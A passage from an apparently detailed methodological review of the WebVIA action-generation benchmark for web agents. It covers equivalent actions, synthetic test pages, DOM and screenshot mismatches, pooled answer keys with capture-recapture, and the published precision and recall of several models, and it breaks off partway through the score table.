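To check the outcome maps, Yuan and colleagues reviewed 30 of the targets on Gitea that disagreed with their boxes. They confirmed 28 and found two false positives. One was a search field that already had the cursor in it after some page loads, so clicking it changed nothing. The other involved the "Delete" links of three labels, the tags that Gitea users attach to issues. The probe treated the three links as one action because they all produce the same visible change, a confirmation dialog, but confirming it would delete a different label in each case.

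The fingerprint covers only what happens immediately after a click, so it cannot distinguish actions whose effects first differ one step later. The probe also records the names of the fields that a form sends but not their values, so two buttons that send different item numbers to the same address would presumably get the same fingerprint.

Errors like the shared dialog probably have little effect on the totals. On the Gitea pages with the most repeatable results, 17.4% of targets disagreed with their boxes. The figure was still 16.1% after excluding every equivalence based on a visible change, except those between a label and its control.

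For WebVIA's purposes, however, merging the three "Delete" links would be correct. Xu and colleagues use repeated "delete item" buttons as an example of redundancy, and count it as a success when their agent recognizes this and stops exploring that branch. One link is enough to show what the page can do, although a user who wants to delete a particular label needs the links kept separate.

The three "Edit" buttons on the recipe page show the opposite mismatch. If each editing window displays the name of its recipe, the visible changes differ, so the probe would record three actions that should count as one under WebVIA's prompt. An outcome map could be used to find duplicate links in a ground-truth set, but it would not reliably group buttons that do the same job for different items.

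### Grouping by kind of function

Researchers in software testing have worked on this grouping problem for longer. *Fragment-Based Test Generation For Web Apps* (Yandrapally and Mesbah, 2021) studies programs that automatically explore a web app to write tests for it. In its example of an address book, adding an address adds a row to a table. A program that treats the page with the longer table as new will explore it, add another address and get another "new" page, so it may never finish.

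A human tester would call pages that differ only in extra rows functional near-duplicates, because the extra rows repeat what a single row offers. Yandrapally and Mesbah compared pages from the example using ten existing similarity measures, some based on the DOM tree and others on screenshots. On most of the measures, two pages that differed only in extra rows were less similar than two pages with different functions.

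Their own method, FragGen, first divides each page into visual blocks. When two pages have different DOM trees, it takes the block around each change and looks for a matching block on the other page. If every changed block has a match, the pages differ only by duplication. A fourth recipe with its own "Edit" button would probably pass this test, since it has the same structure as the other three. On 86,165 pairs of pages labeled by hand, FragGen found 123% more near-duplicates on average than methods that compare whole pages.

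Structure is a better guide than button text to whether two actions are the same. An "Edit" button next to a recipe and one next to the user's profile have the same text but open different forms, so an explorer should try both. Grouping actions by structure still requires deciding how broad each group should be. For example, Nica and colleagues count links to two different projects as one functionality because both lead to a project page.

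Yuan and colleagues recommend that benchmarks list the equivalent elements for each web item. An action generation benchmark could similarly group equivalent actions. The entry for the recipe page would then be "one of `click[4]`, `click[5]` and `click[6]`", and a model could choose any of the three without losing points.

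## How the test pages and their screenshot and DOM pairs are made

On the live web, two models that open the same address may get different pages because advertisements rotate, some parts load late and outside services fail. Xu and colleagues wanted pages that would stay the same, so they used language models to write them. Their training data for WebVIA-Agent covers about 20,000 pages, most or all of them synthetic.

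### From a theme to a working page

The synthesis has four steps:

1. Xu and colleagues start with a list of themes, such as online shopping, news, online maps and portfolios.
2. They put each theme into a template, and OpenAI's o4-mini expands it into a detailed description of the page's layout and interactions.
3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 turns the description into a single-page application built with React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces.
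4. Playwright, a tool that lets programs control a browser, opens the page. The page stays in the collection only if it renders and runs without errors.

The template limits the interactive elements to buttons, input fields and dropdowns. The instructions require Claude to give each of these elements a meaningful effect, avoid empty placeholder sections, and use a fixed address for every picture so that it stays the same after a reload. The pages still depend on outside servers for React and their pictures.

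The check in step 4 is fairly weak, because a page can run without errors and still have a button that does nothing. For the pages used to train WebVIA's code-writing model, people also tried a sample of the interactions, and the "vast majority" worked as expected. That is good enough for training data, but someone needs to check the individual actions in a test's answer key.

The three kinds of element match WebVIA's three operations almost exactly, so the answer format looks more complete than it would on the open web. For example, people usually drag a real online map and zoom with the mouse wheel, but a synthetic map page has to offer these functions through buttons and text fields.

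Xu and colleagues report that WebVIA-Agent has trouble with function plotters as well as calculators. Many plotters draw their graphs on a canvas, an area of the page that a script paints pixel by pixel. A new formula can therefore change the picture without adding anything to the DOM tree.

### Marking the interactive elements

The WebEnv environment opens these pages and produces a full-page screenshot and a DOM tree with numbered elements for each. Numbering the elements should be easy on the synthetic pages, because HTML has standard tags for buttons, input fields and dropdowns. On a real site, a developer can make any block of text clickable by attaching a script to it, and the DOM tree may not show that the text is clickable.

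Xu and colleagues do not publish their rule for deciding what counts as interactive. *Prune4Web* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical rule, which keeps elements with tags such as link, button or input, and elements whose `role` attribute marks them as something like a checkbox. Nearby text is then attached to the closest interactive element. This rule would miss a clickable block with neither a suitable tag nor a role.

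*ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that collected training data for computer-use agents, recommends making recall of valid interactive elements the main objective of extraction, because a model can ignore an extra element in the tree but can't name one that has no identifier.

The extractor also needs a rule for how much of the surrounding structure to keep. BrowserGym, a software environment for web agents, uses the accessibility tree, a version of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. According to *Region4Web* (2026), BrowserGym's text version of the tree drops wrapper elements that have no properties of their own, so grouped items collapse into a flat list. If the recipe page used such wrappers, the model would get a list of recipe names and "Edit" buttons and would have to infer from their order which belonged together. *Region4Web* keeps a wrapper if at least two of its branches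 contain something visible. It also adds the address of any link or image that has no name, because the model would otherwise have no description of it.

When an answer has several steps, an identifier can point to the wrong element after an earlier step changes the page. To run `enter[7][Red lentil soup], click[8]`, WebEnv finds element 8, the "Save" button, by its XPath. If the XPath counts positions, and typing the name makes a new button appear above "Save", the same path could lead to the wrong button. *Region4Web* avoids this by using identifiers that stay with an element when the page around it changes.

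### Selecting instead of detecting

With only a screenshot of the recipe page, a model would have to find six controls and distinguish them from the text and decoration. The marked DOM tree already identifies the controls, so a short program could go through it and write a click for every button without using the screenshot.

The model still has to decide which steps to combine, which of several similar controls to pick and what to leave out. These decisions require understanding what the controls do, but mostly don't require finding them in an image. Xu and colleagues don't report a version of the test without the DOM tree, so the two abilities can't be separated in their scores.

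*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes an option called Set-of-Marks, which links the tree to the screenshot by drawing each element's box and identifier on the image. Xu and colleagues don't mention doing this, so their models presumably have to match `[5]` to a particular "Edit" button using the text and order of the tree.

Models have more trouble selecting the right element as the list grows. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used real pages with DOM trees of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. A model's accuracy was 46.80% with the full list of elements and 88.28% with a filtered shortlist. The models were looking for one element that matched a stated sub-task, so these figures do not apply to action generation, but a long list probably makes that harder too.

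Synthetic pages are much smaller. Xu and colleagues also built a benchmark for their code-writing model. Its 50 synthesized pages have 8 to 12 functional components each on average. If the pages in the Action Generation Set are similar, models rarely have to search through hundreds of candidates.

### Choosing the 87 page states

Xu and colleagues built the Action Generation Set in this order:

1. They selected 100 pages with diverse themes.
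2. WebVIA-Agent explored each page and collected the states it could reach.
3. Several leading models proposed actions for each state.
4. From each page, they kept the state with the richest set of interactions.
5. Human annotators checked the pooled proposals for those states.

The result was 87 samples. Xu and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other 13 pages. The annotators may have rejected them.

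Taking one state per page spreads a small test over many layouts and stops a single complicated page from dominating the score. But the test then cannot show whether a model handles successive states of the same page consistently.

WebVIA-Agent collects the candidate states and is also one of the models tested, which could bias the test in its favor. The candidates come only from the parts of each page that it can already operate. If it overlooks a button, any state behind that button can't be selected, and neither can states that require dragging or hovering.

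The rule about the richest state may reduce that advantage, because a page's first state often has the most available actions and the agent needs no skill to reach it. Under WebVIA's prompt, the correct list includes only the dialog's own controls when a dialog is open, so states with dialogs would seldom be the richest. But if most of the 87 samples are first states, they hardly test the instructions about pop-ups and earlier clicks.

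Rich states also reduce the penalty for listing too many actions. Suppose a model lists ten actions on each of two pages, including every valid one. Its precision is 80% if the page has eight valid actions, but only 20% if it has two. Keeping the richest state removes many states with few valid actions.

The richness count also appears to come from the models' proposals before the annotators checked them, so a state could have been chosen partly because it had many proposals that turned out not to work.

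### Whether the 100 pages are synthetic

Xu and colleagues never plainly say whether the pages in UIExplore-Bench are synthetic or real, though they describe those in their code-generation benchmark as "synthesized". Two details suggest that the UIExplore-Bench pages are synthetic too. They built their synthetic environment because they considered real pages unsuitable for controlled training and reproducible evaluation. They also describe the 100 pages as having diverse "themes", the word they use for the starting point of the synthesis.

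However, WebEnv can also open real pages, and the project page says WebVIA-Agent explores "real web pages". The released files do not settle the question. In December 2025, zai-org's WebVIA-Agent repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, contained model weights and configuration files but no benchmark pages, and the paper's Hugging Face entry linked to no dataset.

On this evidence, the test pages are probably synthetic rather than real, and the difference matters for comparing models. WebVIA-Agent was trained on thousands of pages from this pipeline, so a test on more of them would measure it on the kind of page it was trained on. Claude Sonnet 4 might also find such pages easier, since it wrote them. Xu and colleagues show WebVIA-Agent operating several real sites without further training, but these are selected demonstrations with no scores.

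### Recorded, self-hosted and synthetic pages

Benchmark builders can use synthetic pages, record real ones, or run a real web application on their own servers. The table compares the three approaches.

| | Recorded real pages | Self-hosted applications | Synthetic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Mind2Web | Gitea and Oscar | WebVIA's training pages |
| Variety | Many sites and designs | Few applications, with many similar pages | Many themes, few kinds of control |
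| Running an action | Impossible or unreliable | Possible | Possible |
| Restoring the page | Reload the recording | Reload, and protect or restore the database | Reload |

Recorded pages have realistic clutter and layouts, but they may lack the evidence needed to judge an action. Yuan and colleagues found that the released Mind2Web pages lack almost all element attributes, including link addresses, so they could identify an equivalent element for only 1.3% of the 4,838 click steps they examined. On the more repeatable Gitea pages, where they could run the clicks, 566 of 4,436 working targets (about 13%) had a duplicate link elsewhere. Because the sites differ, comparing these rates doesn't directly measure what the recordings lost, but such duplicates can't be identified without link addresses.

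A more complete recording keeps more of the page's behavior. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) used SingleFile, which packs a page and its resources into one HTML file. Some interactions still work when the file is opened in a browser, but it may not reproduce logins, server requests, timers or changes of state. If "Save" does nothing in the recording, the button may be broken, or it may only need a server that the recording lacks.

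Collecting the recordings introduces another bias, against sites that block automated visitors. Anti-bot systems kept *XBIDetective* (2025), a tool for finding visual differences between browsers, from opening some sites, and its developers skipped pages containing phrases such as "403 Forbidden". A benchmark builder who does the same gets cleaner data but fewer pages from such sites.

Self-hosted applications behave as they do in real use, and the tester controls the server. Yuan and colleagues filled two of them, Gitea and Oscar, with fixed data and, on Oscar, reversed every database change that a page view caused. The databases were identical before and after hundreds of clicks on each page. But this work produced only 94 pages from Gitea and 60 from Oscar. Pages from one application also share menus and design conventions, so 94 of them vary much less than pages from 94 different sites.

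For action generation, self-hosted applications seem best for checking whether an answer key is right, while recordings are better for testing how well models handle the variety of real layouts. Synthetic pages are easy enough to produce for large-scale training, but a model that scores well on them may still fail on controls that the template excludes.

### Where the screenshot and the DOM tree disagree

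The screenshot and DOM tree of a page state can contain different elements. If an element is only in the tree, a model may list an action that nobody can perform. If an element is only in the screenshot, it has no identifier, so WebVIA's format cannot express an action on it, even a valid one.

**Off-screen elements.** A normal screenshot shows only the part of the page that fits in the window, while the tree covers the whole page. In one example from *Prune4Web*, a film page continues for 5,191 pixels below the visible part. WebEnv's full-page screenshots solve most of this problem, although a list that scrolls inside its own panel can still have hidden entries. BrowserGym gives each element a visibility ratio between 0 and 1, which helps a model or a filter find elements that are partly or completely out of view.

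**Covered and disabled elements.** *Building Browser Agents* (2025) warns that a structured snapshot may not record which elements are in front, so an agent may click something behind an open dialog. WebVIA's tree probably has the same problem, since zai-org's rule against selecting obscured buttons would be unnecessary if the extractor already removed them.

*WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark for web pages written by AI models, gives its automated judge rules for similar cases. The judge must not treat hidden text as visible just because it is in the DOM. To decide whether a control is disabled, the judge looks first for `pointer-events: none`, a style that makes an element ignore the mouse, then for a `disabled` attribute, and then for class names that suggest the control is disabled. If an extractor drops these details to shorten the tree, the model has to judge by whether the control looks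 gray.

The browser itself draws some parts of the interface, such as the open list of a standard dropdown and simple confirmation dialogs. *ScaleCUA* reports that Playwright's screenshots omit these parts. The omission has little effect on WebVIA's `select` operation as long as the tree includes the dropdown's options, because `select` can choose an option such as "Oldest" without opening the list.

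*ScaleCUA* works around the omission by expanding the dropdown within the page and replacing each browser dialog with an identical-looking copy whose buttons do not work. That may be acceptable for collecting screenshots, but in an action generation test the copies would add controls that look valid and have no effect.

A canvas is a single element in the DOM tree, whatever a script has drawn on it. A drawing program could show twenty clickable tools on a canvas, and the tree would contain only one identifier for all of them. *Beyond Pixels* (2025), a study of ways to shorten DOM snapshots, lists this as a limit of such snapshots.

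**Embedded pages.** An iframe displays one web page inside another, such as a payment form or a video player. If the inner page comes from a different site, browsers prevent scripts on the outer page from reading the inner page's DOM, even though its contents appear in the screenshot. An extractor that runs only in the outer page would miss every control in a payment form embedded from another site.

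Such frames are common. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a study of browser-agent security, counted 15,968 of them on 1,270 pages, or about 13 per page. Many presumably held advertisements or tracking code with nothing useful to click. The study captured all but 114 by connecting to each frame separately through Chrome's developer tools. It also had to renumber the elements, because separate frames can use the same number for different elements, which would make `click[5]` ambiguous.

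## How models and annotators form the ground-truth set

Xu and colleagues made the ground-truth set for each of the 87 page states by merging several models' proposals and having people remove the bad ones. They describe the models only as "leading models such as" Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The paper describes no step for adding actions that every model missed. It also does not report how many annotators checked each page, how often they agreed, or whether they tried the actions in a browser. If the annotators only looked at the screenshots, they had to guess about cases such as pressing "Search" with an empty search box.

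The words "such as" mean that other models may also have contributed. At least three of the seven models in the published comparison contributed to the ground-truth set, but their scores are not clearly higher than the others'.

The appendix also describes each sample as a single target action in natural language, which fits neither this procedure nor the results. Xu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to select nearly all visible elements, yet about 74% of its actions counted as correct. That could hardly happen if each page had many elements but only one correct action. The description may be left over from an earlier design.

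Pooling can find many correct answers that a conventional answer key lacks, even when the key contains few errors. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) compared pooled annotations with standard datasets for entity linking, the task of matching names in a text to entries in a reference work. To produce the pooled annotations, people checked the combined output of several models. In one dataset, 96.4% of the existing annotations passed the same kind of check, but the dataset lacked nearly 65% of the annotations that people had verified from the models.

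### What a perfect filter still misses

Let *V* be the set of all valid actions on a page and *P* the pool. Annotators who make no mistakes keep every valid action in the pool and remove the rest, so the ground-truth set is $V \cap P$. If a model lists the set of actions *L*, its scores are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|L\cap V\cap P|}{|L|} \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|L\cap V\cap P|}{|V\cap P|}$$

True precision and recall would use *V* in place of $V \cap P$. The difference matters most for a model that did not contribute to the pool, because any valid action that only this model finds counts as an error.

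Suppose a page has 20 valid actions and the pool contains 17 of them. A new model lists 18 valid actions, 15 of which are in the pool. A model that contributed to the pool lists 15 valid actions and 3 invalid ones.

| | Newcomer | Pool contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Valid actions listed | 18 | 15 |
| Invalid actions listed | 0 | 3 |
| Matches with the ground-truth set | 15 | 15 |
| Scored precision | 83.3% | 83.3% |
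| True precision | 100% | 83.3% |
| Scored recall | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| True recall | 90% | 75% |

The two models get identical scores, although the newcomer made no mistakes and found three more valid actions.

The contributor's precision is correct because the annotators checked everything it listed. Its recall is too high by a factor of 20/17, since the three actions missing from the pool are also missing from the denominator. The newcomer's recall happens to be nearly right, but its precision is too low because the benchmark counts three valid actions as invalid.

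An incomplete pool also limits how well a perfect model can score. A new model that listed all 20 valid actions would have a precision of 85% and an F1 of 91.9%. A model that listed only the 17 pooled actions would get 100% on both.

Filtering mistakes add to the problem. If the annotators mistakenly kept one of the contributor's three invalid actions, the ground-truth set would have 18 entries. The contributor's precision and recall would both be 88.9%, and the newcomer's would both be 83.3%. Annotators can only make this mistake with actions that some model proposed, so it tends to help models in the pool and others that propose similar actions. If annotators wrongly remove a valid action, every model that lists it loses precision.

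WebVIA's pool is probably least likely to be missing plain buttons. Each button has an identifier in the DOM tree, so at least one of several strong models should find it. Gaps seem more likely where there is more than one reasonable way to list the actions, such as whether "A to Z" in the recipe page's sorting menu gets its own entry, or which form fields to fill in before clicking "Save". A newly tested model could then lose points for a reasonable choice that isn't in the pool.

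### Pooling in document search

Researchers who evaluate search engines have dealt with this problem for decades. They need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but nobody can read half a million documents for every query. In pooling, which Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975, people judge only the top results from a range of search systems. Every document outside this pool is then treated as irrelevant (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007, *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*). Soboroff (2010) calls this the pooling assumption and says it is clearly not true.

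An incomplete set can still rank systems fairly if the missing documents would have helped them all about equally. Zobel investigated this in 1998 using data from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of search evaluations run by NIST, the US standards agency. The pools had missed many relevant documents, so measured recall was probably too high. But according to NIST's summary of the study, the main collections were not biased against systems that had not contributed to the pools. The additional relevant documents were spread fairly evenly across systems and very unevenly across topics. If WebVIA's set has a similar pattern, a few pages could account for most of the missing actions.

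Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested a 1999 pool on search methods that did not exist when it was made. The TREC-8 collection has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics. Its pool combined the top 100 results per topic from 71 runs, where a run is one system's results for all the topics. Voorhees and colleagues added three neural search models, two keyword baselines and most of the 1999 runs left out of the original pool. This produced 3,842 unjudged documents, and new assessors found only 158 of them (about 4%) relevant.

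Adding the 158 documents to the answer key barely changed the ranking of the systems. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was above 0.99, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The old answer key was therefore fair to the new models, at least for this collection.

Much of that pool's quality came from people. In some of the 1999 runs, a person reworded the queries or went through the results, and 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents entered the pool only through these manual runs. Voorhees and colleagues removed those documents and tried to recover them with the neural models and the automatic runs that the first pool had left out, but they recovered fewer than 100. This test is the closest parallel to WebVIA's procedure, in which models make all the proposals and people only filter them.

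Losing about a thousand relevant documents still had little effect on the ranking, with a tau of 0.98 on the main measure. The automatic systems had mostly not found those documents, so their scores barely changed. Similarly, WebVIA's ground-truth set could rank similar models correctly while overstating the recall of all of them.

In simulations, however, Yilmaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, found that pools built only from traditional search systems could bias the evaluation of neural ones. Voorhees and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the quality of the pools, because the simulations used fewer top results from each system. WebVIA's pool includes the models' full lists, so it avoids this problem, but those lists may come from only a few models.

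More proposals do not necessarily make a pool fairer. In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees (2020) argues that the goal is an unbiased set of relevant documents rather than the largest one. In one example, a topic had 324 relevant documents, and 98 of the top 100 documents in a single run were relevant. A method that concentrated on the most productive runs took a third of its relevant documents from that run and neglected other runs. A model that proposes many more actions than the rest could similarly skew WebVIA's pool, unless the pool is nearly complete.

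Only about 4% of the unjudged documents in the TREC-8 experiment were relevant, so treating them as irrelevant was usually correct. By contrast, on a synthetic page whose designers required every control to work, an unpooled action on a real control is much more likely to be valid, so counting it as wrong is riskier.

The other difference is size. Search researchers need pools because their collections are enormous, but a person can try every control on a page that has only a dozen. Doing so would find any button that all the models had missed, though typed text and sequences of steps would still require judgment.

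### Leaving one contributor out

Zobel also introduced a test for whether a pool is unfair to newcomers. Buckley and colleagues call it "leave out uniques". It treats each contributor as if it had arrived after the pool was finished:

1. Find the correct items that only this contributor proposed.
2. Remove them from the ground-truth set.
3. Score the contributor again and compare the result with its original score.

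If the pool contributor in the table was the only model to propose two of its 15 valid actions, removing those two would leave 15 actions in the ground-truth set, of which it listed 13. Its F1 would fall from 85.7% to 78.8%, so being in the pool would have raised its F1 by almost seven percentage points.

In several TREC collections, the average change in score was between 0.5% and 2.2%. Buckley and colleagues considered this small enough to ignore, because choosing different human assessors can change scores by as much. Some cross-language collections had larger average changes, up to 8.0%.

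A single system can lose far more than the average. In a 2005 collection, one run would have scored 23% lower if it had not contributed to the pool. Of the 2,750 documents it added, about 405 were relevant and came from no other run. It built its queries from documents that people had judged relevant in an earlier collection, using up to 250 terms per topic. The other systems favored documents containing the words of the topic title, and the collection was large enough for these to crowd out other relevant documents. A pool of web actions might have a similar bias toward clearly labeled buttons over unlabeled icons.

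Removing one contributor at a time can make a pool look fairer than it is if a very similar contributor remains. For this reason, the *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) also removed all of a team's runs together. Tau was close to 0.99 with one run left out and lower with a whole team left out, though the organizers still considered the lower value high enough. The equivalent for language models would be to leave out all of one company's models, since Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, could benefit from Claude Sonnet 4's proposals without having made any itself.

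Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, tested 11 search systems by removing the results that only one model family had found, one family at a time. This reversed the order of two systems ten times on one dataset, eight times on another, once on a third and never on the fourth. They attribute the lack of reversals on the fourth to greater overlap between the families' results.

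They solve this by judging whatever a new system adds to the pool. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and this removed all 19 reversals. For an action generation benchmark, an annotator would check only the new system's actions that are not already in the pool. In the earlier example, these are the three valid actions that counted against the system, and adding them would raise its precision to 100% and its recall to 90%.

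The benchmark would then have to score the older models again. Nelson and colleagues point out that enlarging the set lowers every older system's recall on a given query by the same factor, so their order by recall on that query stays the same. Their order by F1 can change. Suppose model A lists ten actions, all valid, and model B lists 16, of which 12 are valid. With 18 actions in the ground-truth set, A leads with an F1 of 71.4% to B's 70.6%. If a new model adds four valid actions to the set and the answers from A and B stay the same, B leads by 63.2% to 62.5%.

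A benchmark could report how much of a new system's answer nobody has judged, even without changing the ground-truth set. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) uses two counts for this: the number of a new system's results that have no judgment, and the number of those that people find relevant. If the first count is large, the score may be unreliable. The second count shows how much credit the system could be losing.

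Xu and colleagues report neither a leave-one-out test nor these counts. An outsider would need each model's original proposals to run the test, because the merged set does not show which model proposed what.

Buckley and colleagues note that if all the contributors are very similar, their finds overlap so much that removing one changes almost nothing. The pool then appears fair in the test even if all of them missed the same things, and more data from the same models would not fix this. Voorhees and colleagues call such undetected problems "unknown unknowns".

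### Estimating what every model missed

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many items nobody has found. Ecologists developed it to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a third of the population.

With two models, the valid actions on each model's list take the place of the two batches. If the first model found $n_1$ valid actions, the second found $n_2$, and *m* of them are on both lists, the estimated total is

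$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one model found 15 valid actions, the other found 12, and 10 were on both lists. The first model found 10 of the second model's 12, or 83%. If it also found 83% of all the valid actions, there are 15 × 12 / 10 = 18 in total. The two lists contain 17 different actions, so one is probably missing.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the use of capture-recapture in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects found by each inspector as one capture. A crowdsourcing study described in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (Luggen et al., 2019) is an even closer parallel. Its participants listed items such as ice cream flavors, and the researchers used capture-recapture to estimate the total number of items.

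The estimate is imprecise when the lists are short. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which combined two patient databases, used an adjusted formula:

$$\hat{N}=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1$$

For the two models, this gives 17.9 instead of 18. The usual 95% confidence interval extends to about 20, so even if the method's assumptions hold, three actions could be missing rather than one.

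The two sources must be independent, and every item must have the same chance of appearing in a given source. Both assumptions are hard to meet because language models learn from similar data and read the same DOM tree, and some controls are much easier to recognize than others.

Suppose the page really has 20 valid actions, and two of them are clicks on small icons that neither model recognizes as buttons. These clicks appear on neither list, so they do not affect $n_1$, $n_2$ or *m*. The estimate is still 18, roughly the number of actions these two models can find.

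Actions that are hard but not impossible to find also make the estimate too low. Suppose 10 of the 20 actions are so obvious that both models always list them. Of the other 10, the first model finds five and the second independently finds two, so on average one of these harder actions appears on both lists (10 × 0.5 × 0.2). The lists again have 15 and 12 valid actions, but now they share 11, and the estimate falls to 16.4. The models have already found 16 actions, so the set looks almost complete even though it is missing four.

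Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical records. In France, the hospital staff who code diagnoses in the national hospital database often also report cases to other registers. A case in one source is therefore more likely to be in the other, which makes the estimated total too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because a third is needed to check whether the other two are independent. For a web page, a person who lists the actions without seeing the models' proposals would be a useful third source. If that person finds many actions that none of the models listed, the models tend to miss the same actions.

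Other errors make the estimate too high. Invalid actions do this because they lengthen a list without adding much to the overlap. If one list contains all 20 valid actions and another has 15 valid and 3 invalid ones, the formula gives 20 × 18 / 15 = 24 instead of 20. The annotators should therefore remove invalid actions before applying the formula. Duplicates also raise the estimate. If one model chooses `click[4]` on the recipe page and another chooses `click[5]` for the same function, treating these as different actions reduces the overlap.

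Adding more samples from the same models does not fix shared blind spots. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) used a version of capture-recapture based on how many items appear once and twice across many samples. It treats the result as a minimum, and as an estimate only of what its own sampling process has not yet produced. For WebVIA's pool, an estimate well above the number of pooled actions would be good evidence that some were missing, but an estimate equal to that number would not show that the pool was complete.

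### MobiBench, where people could add actions

Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) used a fuller procedure for *MobiBench*, a benchmark of agents that operate phone apps. The agent has a goal, such as booking a flight, and chooses one action at each step. The answer key lists every action that would be a reasonable next step, such as pressing "Search Flights", typing a destination or opening "Explore Trips". This is next-action prediction with several correct answers, so the key leaves out working buttons that do not help with the goal.

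They built the dataset in four stages:

1. They took tasks and recorded screens from four existing datasets. The recorded action at each step became the default answer.
2. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed all the actions that could reasonably advance the task.
3. Human annotators removed incorrect and redundant proposals and added valid actions that the models had missed.
4. Three annotators independently checked each step, and a majority vote decided which actions to keep.

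Several pilot studies with non-expert annotators led to the procedure. The annotators had trouble choosing a single default action when several were plausible. They were good at removing invalid actions, and they found additional valid ones more easily when they had an initial list. These findings support WebVIA's decision to let models make the first proposals, but they also suggest that annotators could have added to them.

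Starting from a list may still bias annotators toward the kinds of action already on it. Voting can also exclude an unusual but useful action, because if two of the three annotators overlook how it helps, the third cannot keep it in the ground-truth set.

Twenty-seven annotators worked on 508 tasks from 66 apps. The dataset has 4,173 screenshots and 12,339 valid actions, an average of 2.95 per step, on screens with about 37 elements each. Im and colleagues calculate that a benchmark with one answer per step could wrongly reject up to 66% of valid actions. That figure assumes that agents choose evenly among the valid actions, and the real share would be lower if they usually preferred the recorded action.

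To measure the effect on scores, they evaluated one GPT-4.1 agent on tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs agents in live apps. They compared four ways of deciding whether the agent succeeded.

| Evaluation | Success rate, all tasks | Success rate, tasks with complex screens |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, live apps | 32.27% | 17.36% |
| AndroidWorld's automatic checks, live apps | 30.63% | 14.58% |
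| MobiBench, recorded screens | 33.97% | 47.91% |
| One answer per step, recorded screens | 16.18% | 29.16% |

When only one answer per step was accepted, the success rate was about half the human judges' figure, a gap of 16.09 percentage points. Accepting the additional answers on recorded screens raised the success rate from 16.18% to 33.97%.

Missing answers have such a large effect partly because one rejected action fails the whole task. If an answer key were missing a random 5% of valid actions, a perfect agent would fail about 37% of nine-step tasks. In action generation, the same 5% would reduce a perfect model's precision only to 95%.

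Im and colleagues report 94.72% agreement between MobiBench and human evaluators. This figure appears to measure how close their overall success rates are, rather than how often they agreed about an action or a task. MobiBench's rate of 33.97% differs from the evaluators' 32.27% by about 5.3% of the evaluators' rate, and subtracting that from 100% gives the reported agreement.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such a comparison. MobiBench's success rate was nearly three times the judges' on the 16 tasks with complex screens, which average more than 40 elements, but it was lower than the judges' on the longest tasks (at least 12 steps), at 19.54% compared with 24.52%.

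Im and colleagues attribute the overestimate on complex screens to the recorded paths. After any valid action, MobiBench moves the agent to the next screen on the default path, which is often the shortest route. In a live app, an agent that chose a longer route would have to complete it. The 94.72% is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are correct, though letting people add missed actions is still a clear improvement on WebVIA's procedure.

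## How predictions are scored, and what seven models scored

Once a page has a ground-truth set, scoring an answer is mostly counting. Some actions appear in both the answer and the ground-truth set (true positives, *tp*), some only in the answer (false positives, *fp*), and some only in the ground-truth set (false negatives, *fn*). Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, give the standard definitions:

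$$\text{precision}=\frac{tp}{tp+fp} \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{tp}{tp+fn} \qquad F_1=\frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp+fp+fn}$$

Suppose a page has 10 actions in its ground-truth set, and a model lists 12 actions, 9 of which match. Precision is 9/12, or 75%, and recall is 9/10, or 90%. F1 is 18/22, or 81.8%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays closer to the lower score than an ordinary average does. If the model listed only one action on this page, and it was correct, precision would be 100% and recall 10%. Their ordinary average would be 55%, but F1 would be 18.2%.

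None of these scores depends on how many wrong actions the model correctly left out. That suits action generation, because a page with a text box that accepts any text has too many wrong actions to count.

The chess study that asked for all the legal moves of one piece used the Jaccard index instead of F1. The Jaccard index is *tp* divided by the sum of all three counts, which gives 9/13, or 69.2%, on the example page. It ranks individual answers in the same order as F1 but gives a lower score to any answer that is partly right, so percentages from the two tests aren't directly comparable.

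### The published scores

Xu and colleagues tested seven models on the 87 page states. One, WebVIA-Agent, is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, which has about 9 billion parameters. The other six are general-purpose commercial models. The last column of the table, which is not in their paper, is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall they report.

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Reported F1 (%) | Harmonic mean (%) |
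|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVIA-Agent | 82.37 | 92.61 | 85.30 | 87.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.16 | 89.67 | 83.38 | 85.20 |
| o4-mini | 79.01 | 91.80 | 83.16 | 84.93 |
| GPT-5 | 81.66 | 88.41 | 81.85 | 84.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 75.29 | 95.18 | 81.72 | 84.07 |
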